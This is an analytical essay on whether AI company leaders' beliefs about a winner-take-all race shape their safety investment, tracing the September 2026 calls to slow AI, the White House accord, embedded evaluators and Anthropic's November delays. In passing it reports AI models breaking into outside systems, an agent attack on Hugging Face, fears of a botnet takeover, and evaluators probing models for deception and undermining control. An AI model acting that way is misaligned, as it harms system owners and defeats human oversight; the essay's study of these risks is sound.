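The institute's indicator on extreme risks is the closest these ratings come to a systematic measure of leaders' beliefs. The institute's staff collect leaders' statements and assess how often, specifically and prominently the leaders discuss catastrophe. They don't record what leaders say about the rewards of winning, how long a lead would last, or whether rivals would stop. The experts also see a company's statements alongside its safety record, so their view of one can influence their view of the other.

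A better study would start with every dated interview, speech, essay, filing and released email from each leader, including those that never mention the race. Otherwise a leader who gives a hundred interviews will seem more preoccupied with winning than one who gives five. At least two people should code each statement independently, with the names removed and without knowing what the company did next. They would need to give separate scores for the leader's views on the size of the prize, the length of the lead and the behaviour of rivals. The study should also keep statements to investors apart from statements to regulators.

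Measuring safety investment requires data that companies mostly don't publish, such as safety's share of R&D compute measured by a common method, the number of days outside testers had with each model, and whether the company released the model on schedule. Monthly data would show whether leaders' stated beliefs or safety investment changed first.

Following companies for longer would help more than adding companies. A study needs about 30 independent cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and there aren't 30 frontier companies. Following six companies for five years would yield 120 quarterly observations, but these would provide much less information than 120 independent cases, because each company usually changes little from one quarter to the next and they all react to the same events. The most useful observations would come from times when one leader's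 expectations changed and the others' didn't, for instance after a test result that only one company had seen.

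## The September 2026 calls to slow down and what followed

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of four frontier companies publicly endorsed slowing AI development. They didn't address how much the winner would get, so their winner-take-all beliefs may not have changed. But each now had less reason to expect the others to refuse to slow down. If expecting rivals to refuse keeps the race going, the companies should have behaved differently afterwards.

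### The weeks before

Much of the pressure came from the companies' own employees. In July, more than 1,200 of them petitioned the US government for international tools to slow AI down. A few days before 12 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, by the blogger Trent (2026), Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

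*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, 51 days before the midterm elections, members of Congress were asking the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training that summer, after their models broke into other organizations' systems, so only action beyond those pauses counts as a response to the September calls. Anthropic's later position can also be compared with its written argument in February that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe", as Futurism reported.

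### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. In January he had called substantially slowing AI untenable, and he now gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

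Amodei also wrote that companies would use the extra time to study how to prevent AI models from deceiving people or carrying out attacks. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he wrote, models were too weak to do either, so researchers could have learned little about prevention from them. Current models do both. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

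He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
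3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but a company could take it without slowing down.

Berkowitz describes how the others responded. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Berkowitz adds that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he did sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman also pledged to give evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right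 direction but that the details needed working through. Zuckerberg, who had argued in August against slowing down, was not among the four.

Musk and Hassabis endorsed an argument, but only Anthropic and OpenAI made commitments specific enough for outsiders to check later.

The same day, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He had given the interview on the Friday, so he wasn't responding to Amodei's essay. For scale, Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

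OpenAI can raise money privately, and staying private lets it avoid publishing a prospectus as revealing as Anthropic's. We therefore can't count the whole $81 billion as what Altman gave up for safety. Still, a leader who thought the next year would decide a winner-take-all race would be reluctant to turn down a large source of money, unless the company already had as much as it could use.

### How much slowing the lead over China allows

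Amodei wrote that, under his proposal, pacing by democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would pull ahead.

If American companies were six months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese companies continued as before, the lead would be gone after a year. The Americans would then be six months behind where they would otherwise have been. However they spread out the slowdown, they couldn't delay by more than six months in total without losing first place.

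Amodei wanted an extra year or two. By his own rule, democracies could take that much time only if their lead were at least that long or if China slowed down too. After Kimi K3, the lead in released models was probably much shorter than a year. His plan therefore depends either on lengthening the lead, which is why he keeps asking for tighter controls on chip exports, or on the third step, which he considered harder.

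His belief about the race between countries limits how much safety he will accept in the race between companies, even if all the companies agree. A leader who thought China could catch up without gaining a lasting advantage would not have this limit.

By late November Amodei was more relaxed about this constraint. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his answer to the objection about China, which is that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. There had also been some progress on the third step, as Amodei's second essay praised the White House for moving towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries handle an emergency, but it doesn't limit how fast either develops AI.

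David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He then challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

The challenge is useful because it asks for action, but failing it wouldn't prove a company insincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still do worse by slowing alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI had carried on at full speed, that would have fit both Sacks's explanation and a sincere wish for rules that bind everyone. Slowing down alone would be more informative, because a company that only wanted to handicap its rivals would have no reason to do it.

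### The White House accord

On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Anthropic said one of its pledges was to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

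Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Pichai attended the meeting, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump backed building more data centers the same day. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

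Seventeen days earlier, four of the leaders had agreed that the industry should slow down. Through the accord, more companies agreed to outside checks, but audits and board oversight don't require anyone to slow down. A company could sign it without giving up much, whatever its leader believed about the race.

Amodei's second step needed more than this. At the end of November he was still outlining what a federal law might contain. He wanted the law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he didn't want it to weaken companies' legal liability for harm. Mowshowitz thought an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's November position is closer to what the draft's critics wanted, though it is still a proposal.

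### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began keeping its main promise within five weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators should be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess.

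The six-person METR team has desks in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

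The promise carried some risk for Anthropic. METR published its doubts about the company's monitoring on 20 October and its findings on faster AI research on 5 November, both in the weeks before the share sale. Anthropic heavily redacted the second, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely and tell readers where they depended on something it couldn't show. Outsiders learned more than they would have from Anthropic's own reports.

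OpenAI took nine weeks and delivered less. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, introduced a pilot with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models; Goodfire, an interpretability company; and Transluce, which studies how AI models behave.

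The terms vary between organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of the group's staff will work inside OpenAI, with "scoped rules of access", to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. They will examine models during training, in tests and in internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to review OpenAI's tests of its models for deception, manipulation and cheating.

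These are serious investigations, and Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under. But they have a fixed end and a defined scope, so they don't provide the "ongoing, employee-like access" that Amodei described. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

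Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he concluded that the pilot didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September. If he is right that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, the accord made the retreat easier, because it gave the company a weaker promise to keep.

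### What Anthropic did alone in November

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further than his first because it included steps that directly affect speed. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect models customers can already use.

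Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. It may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely in recent months, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came mainly from the teams that build its models, which work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models efficiently). These new transfers are more likely to slow Anthropic's progress towards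 more powerful AI than its earlier transfer of 150 engineers to security, which began in April, because those engineers had been working on products.

Anthropic also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Without knowing how many were serious, we can't tell how much safer the fixes made the company.

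The most original measure was a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommended a law requiring a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could later extend.

How much a wait slows a company depends on its length. Suppose a company used to need 120 days to produce each new generation, and help from AI has cut this to 60. With a 14-day wait, a generation takes 74 days, which is still about 1.6 times as fast as before. A 60-day wait brings the total back to 120 days, cancelling the speed-up, and a 90-day wait makes the company slower than it was before AI helped. These figures overstate the slowdown, because researchers keep working during the wait and can still use the previous model.

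In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) harshly criticized the 14-day waiting periods. He supposed that Anthropic would lose control of its AI after six more generations, so the waiting periods would delay that moment by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He wanted Anthropic to stop even if nobody else did. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a first small step, and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

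The difference between 14 and 60 days roughly shows the effect of competition. Amodei thinks 60 days or more would be right for everyone, but his company will do only 14 alone. He doesn't appear to doubt the danger, since he chose the longer period himself. He won't commit to it alone because rivals might not wait, a concern that doesn't require a winner-take-all prize.

### Faster progress during the call for a slowdown

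On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. Five days later, and within two months of calling for slower progress, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress. It based this on what it expected of future models.

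METR's comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic slowed down or sped up after September, so it doesn't establish that the company broke a promise, even if it looks that way. The earlier period ended 11 months before Amodei's first essay, and the models' progress could have sped up at any time in between. METR also thought that much of the evidence Anthropic had removed was open to several interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the faster progress that Amodei wanted to slow was well under way two months before he wrote about it.

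Both companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. By then OpenAI had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2.

Anthropic's pause in general releases therefore came just after it had released a new model. That makes the pause a smaller sacrifice, at least until a rival overtakes Fable 5.2. Its delay of an internal deployment is better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic already had that model and could have used it to speed up its own research.

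### Which promises were expensive

| Promise or action | What had happened by early December | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and Hassabis endorse Amodei's essay | No specific promise to keep | Almost none |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary checks, no limit on speed | Low |
| OpenAI stays private in 2026 | Kept so far | Possibly high, but safety may not be the only reason |
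| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | METR team in place and publishing | Moderate: critical findings just before a share sale |
| OpenAI admits embedded evaluators | Temporary pilots with limited scope | Low to moderate |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced as an experiment | Low |
| Anthropic moves more than 100 technical staff | Under way | Substantial |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | Substantial, though partly recoverable |

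Anthropic can recover some of the cost of postponing pretraining because other teams can use the chips. It had been paying high prices for short-term computing in the third quarter, so spare capacity was valuable. But it can't recover the lost time, and if a rival releases its next model six weeks before Anthropic does, customers who can switch easily may do so.

Investors didn't seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had thought a six-week delay could decide who dominates AI for good, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. The shares had dropped below their offer price the week before, and rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company hasn't confirmed. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign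 that Anthropic believed it was comfortably ahead.

If they did, the delay is less useful for deciding between the two hypotheses. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race in September, and the company was already selling a new model when it announced the delay. A company that is ahead can be cautious whether its leader cares mainly about winning or about safety. The delay still counts against the simplest version of the less-safety hypothesis, in which a leader who believes in a runaway advantage can't give up six weeks for any reason.

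It also isn't clear that the September endorsements caused what Anthropic did in November. Criticism of the company had grown in the meantime. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had stated that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months. Anthropic recruits people who care about safety, so it had a commercial reason to respond even if it had learned nothing new about its rivals' intentions.

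### Why three months is a short test

Only 12 weeks passed between Amodei's first essay and early December. Pretraining a large model and preparing it for release takes months, so the models released in November were probably far along in development before anyone called for a slowdown. The model that Anthropic postponed would not have reached customers by December anyway. Any effect on Anthropic's releases should appear in 2027.

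The same is true of the evaluators. If Apollo Research began work when it announced its pilot, it will finish in mid-March. Until then, OpenAI can't show whether the pilot was a step towards permanent access or a substitute for it. The 14-day wait applies only when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, which may not have happened yet under the new rule.

The companies may also have behaved unusually well during these weeks. The Hugging Face attack was recent, an election was approaching, and Anthropic was selling shares while journalists were examining it closely. A promise is easier to keep when many people are watching and no rival has yet taken advantage of it. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to start the postponed training. That decision will be harder if OpenAI or Google has released a better model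 by then.

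## Whether race beliefs are sincere, strategic or self-fulfilling

A leader who says AI companies are in a race may believe it, find it useful to say, or help make it true by saying it. Each possibility implies a different link between leaders' words and their companies' safety investment.

Sincere leaders should say much the same things in private as in public, and their companies should spend money as though those statements were true. Their beliefs should also sometimes lead them to conclusions that hurt their own business. If most leaders are sincere, their statements predict fairly well what their companies will do.

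A strategic leader would change the message to suit the audience, telling investors that only a few companies can win, recruits about a mission, and lawmakers about China. These statements would be of little use for predicting safety budgets because they would reflect what the leader wants from each audience.

Race beliefs are self-fulfilling if they create the race. Companies would then likely speed up when they expect their rivals to, even if the technology and the market haven't changed, and slow down once they see their rivals slow down. The whole industry would likely move together, so comparing its leaders would show little about whether their beliefs predict safety investment.

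A single statement can be sincere, strategic and self-fulfilling. In 2023, Anthropic told investors that nobody would catch the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026. Its founders may have believed this, and saying it also helped them raise money. Once the press reported the prediction, any rival that took it seriously had a reason to hurry, whether or not the prediction was true, because only two or three years remained to catch up.

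### Beliefs that suit the believer

People accept an argument more easily when they want its conclusion to be true. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it makes the sincere and strategic readings hard to separate. Someone who reasons this way believes what they say, so their private emails match their speeches and they will bet their own money on their claims. Tests for sincerity can therefore catch a liar but can't show whether a person's interests shaped their honest beliefs.

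Amodei gave an example in his November essay, where he explained why he decided to work on AI despite the danger. He thinks the chance of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, so a careful company can lower the risk for everyone. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. According to the economic models, a leader who believes this should invest heavily in safety, because the company's own conduct changes the odds. But someone who wanted to run an AI company would also have a motive to believe it.

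Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He didn't say what evidence would convince him. Without a test agreed in advance, a motivated reasoner can always decide that the case for stopping isn't quite strong enough.

Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf doesn't give Altman or Musk the same credit. This seems unfair to Altman on one point, because his private emails from 2015 already expressed the belief that nobody could stop AI.

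Employees seem to argue about this too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, has since accepted invitations to speak about safety to AI company employees. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the companies are in a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" and that people there ask, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" People would have no need to ask this if they thought the danger was only a sales pitch. But the work has continued through years of this discussion, which is also what would happen if people were looking for reasons to carry on.

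### A race that neither side wants

A game with two companies shows how a belief can create a race. Each company chooses to pace or to race without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is your company's payoff and the second is the rival's:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both pace. If a company is sure that its rival will pace, it should pace too, because it gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing. If it is sure that its rival will race, it should race, because it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing.

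Now suppose a company thinks its rival will pace with probability p. Pacing earns the company 4p on average, and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Pacing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so **p must be more than two-thirds**. A company that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to pace will race, because it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from pacing.

If both companies are 60 percent confident, they race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to pace and get 4. Each has then seen the other race and will probably be less trusting next time.

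A stronger winner-take-all belief raises the payoff a company expects from racing alone. If that payoff is 3.5 instead of 3, pacing is worthwhile only when p is above 80 percent. If it is 5, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pacing for every possible p. The company then races whatever it expects its rival to do, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Both companies can end up racing even if only one believes in the larger prize. Suppose your rival thinks a lone racer gets 5 and you think it gets 3. The rival will race, and if you know this, you will race too. An outsider who saw both companies racing couldn't tell which leader expected a single winner.

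Both companies may race even if neither believes in the larger prize. If each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other believes in it, each expects its rival to race with a probability of at least 40 percent, which is enough to make both race. A leader who exaggerates the prize to raise money can therefore start a race by accident, because competitors also hear the pitch.

Credible reassurance helps in the first version of the game. If outside evaluators made each company 70 percent confident that the other would pace, pacing would earn 2.8 and racing 2.7. In the version with a prize of 5, no amount of reassurance is enough, and the payoffs would have to change, for example through a penalty for racing.

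If both companies in the game expect a race, they race, so that belief fulfils itself. But racing doesn't make it true that the winner takes everything. When two companies race for a prize of 5, each gets 2, and neither finds out whether the prize was really that large.

### Talk of a race and the missile gap

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early on about the effects of race talk. They acknowledged that it reflected real changes, as companies were competing for a few talented researchers and countries such as China had announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI. But they examined the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including the incentive to cut corners. In the game, talk of a race makes each side less confident that the other will pace.

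In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and used the term "dangerous fiction" for the story that the United States and China are racing towards decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. He thought the story distorted what was happening and might become self-fulfilling. He was criticising this specific story, not the widely accepted view that the two countries compete over AI.

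The Cold War provides a precedent. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans came to believe that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, and as president he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. In fact the United States had more missiles, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

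The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more long-range missiles than the United States, so something like the gap Americans had feared appeared a decade late. It is hard to say how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one. Khrushchev's boasts were strategic, and many American officials sincerely believed in the gap. Kennedy may have believed in it too, while also using it to help him win the presidential election.

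Satellite photographs helped correct the mistake, because analysts could count launchers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Anyone can try a released model, but photographs can't show what an unreleased one can do or what its developers plan. A mistaken belief about a rival's progress could therefore last longer with AI than it did with missiles.

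### Who promotes the race with China

American technology companies have done much to spread the story of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

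Lobbyists have similarly used the race to argue against state laws. Lawfare describes a campaign for a moratorium on such laws, in which one technology lobbyist argued that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China. We would expect this if the race beliefs were strategic, since the argument reached the people who could grant what the companies wanted, but it doesn't show that the lobbyists disbelieved what they said.

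The belief that AI is a winner-take-all race has spread well beyond the companies that benefit from it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a "winner-takes-all paradigm" that most policymakers and think tanks in Washington have adopted. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

Governments have acted on the belief, and their actions make a race more likely. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American limits on technology exports and China's responses provoke one another. If cornered, China may look for leverage elsewhere, including over Taiwan. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that a large American lead might prompt Beijing to act before the lead became permanent. Amodei, by contrast, thinks such a lead would give democracies time to be careful.

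As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not think that China was yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American companies may be speeding up to beat a rival that isn't yet racing, and their speeding up may persuade China to race.

### Those who think the race is real

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes a passage in which he predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and said that China could still compete. Amodei believes that if China took the lead in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

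People who hold this view can accept nearly everything in the last few paragraphs. The race may be real even if companies exaggerate it for profit. China's official plans may also matter less than its companies' results, and Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with American ones. The United States doesn't have to be certain that China is racing, because in the first version of the game, racing is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will race is above one in three.

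The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* gives a bleaker version of the argument. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could win, but the first country to build AGI might keep its monopoly almost indefinitely. Both governments could then launch AGI knowing it is unsafe, because each would be more afraid of the other getting it first. The game with a prize of 5 models this situation.

The disagreement therefore depends mostly on the size of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and think that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk. Rendall and colleagues also report arguments that countermeasures would protect a rival's nuclear weapons even from superintelligence, and that spies would soon steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. They add that humanity could lose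 control of the AI, in which case neither country wins, a possibility the game leaves out. If racing made that outcome more likely, a large enough chance of it would make racing a bad choice even for someone who believed in the prize.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he wants people who talk about "the lead" to say which abilities they mean, how large the difference is and how long it will last. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more of its factories. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if one country's AI could break into weapons systems and the other country's AI couldn't detect the break-in.

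### How long leads have lasted

The lead in AI has changed hands often, which suggests that leads don't tend to last. Between March 2024 and March 2025, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each took first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous answers. These votes measure preference, which is not quite the same as capability, but customers' preferences matter in a commercial race.

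Followers have also caught up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in that ranking about a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable model, which anyone could download, about four months later.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more recent case. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting weaknesses in software. The lead in this ability, which both governments care about, lasted about eight months. The three cases measure different things and are too few to establish a trend, but none of them shows a lead of years.

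Prices have fallen quickly too. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Customers therefore received most of the gains from that level of AI within two years. A company can still charge a high price for its newest model, but only until others catch up.

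So far, the market seems to give first movers a moderate advantage. People who believe in a single winner reply that this record comes from a period when humans did nearly all the research. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research. If recursive self-improvement changes how quickly followers catch up, most of the existing evidence comes from before that change.

Suppose two AI companies follow the same path, with one six months behind the other, and each company's speed depends only on how good its own AI is. When AI begins to speed up AI research, it speeds up the leader first and the follower six months later. The follower still reaches every level six months after the leader, however fast both are moving.

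A six-month lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. In this example, self-improvement widens the capability gap without making the lead last longer. The leader takes everything only if it can use those six months to stop the follower from catching up, perhaps by buying up the chips or attacking the follower's systems.

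Real companies don't follow identical paths. A leader that earns more from its better model can buy more computing power and pull further ahead. But followers have caught up partly by copying, since AI knowledge is "leaky", as Lawfare put it, and others can train on a released model's answers. If the leading companies keep their best models for internal research, others can't copy them, and followers' past success at catching up will be a poor guide to the future.

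We can test the two views by tracking how many months followers take to match the leader as AI does more of the research. Belief in a runaway advantage should weaken if the delay stays near four to eight months and strengthen if it grows steadily. The outside assessors now working inside Anthropic could help by comparing its unreleased models with the models rivals sell.

### The November statement against Anthropic

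On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They object that it is trying to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". They also accuse it of using safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests.

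*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of describing recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its pause promises in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. They agree on so little that they probably distrust Anthropic for different reasons. Some have interests of their own. For example, Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, hosts open models that compete with Claude.

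The statement makes two accusations. The first is using safety as a brand to court investors, which would be strategic. The second describes motivated reasoning, as Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but it did so openly. It published the new policy with its reasons, and major newspapers covered it. It also does warn about self-improvement while pursuing it. This doesn't prove that it is insincere, because a leader who fears the technology will still race in the two-player game if a rival seems likely enough to race. But Anthropic's warnings alone are poor evidence that it will be careful.

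In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried "to create a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

### Anthropic's reply to its critics

Amodei had given a fuller defence a month earlier, in answer to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Mowshowitz listed Calvin's nine complaints, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weakened safety policy, and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed Claude's hacking of outside systems on "misconfiguration" instead of misaligned goals. The company later walked back the letter. Calvin also objected to its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

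Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included strict filters against help with biological weapons, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Claude, and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. In response to Calvin's complaints, he wrote that the computing deals and similar items were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the comment better.

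The delay of Mythos is the easiest of the nine decisions to quantify. Anthropic had the model in February and made it generally available in June, and Amodei said the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If GLM-5.3 ended that lead in October, Anthropic gave up about four months of an eight-month lead. That is hard to dismiss as branding, although Anthropic let selected partners use the model for cyber defence during the delay.

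Amodei also mentioned giving 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. At a $1 trillion valuation, that stock would be worth $50 billion. The gift works like a small windfall clause, but it leaves 95 percent of the financial reward for winning in place and doesn't slow AI development.

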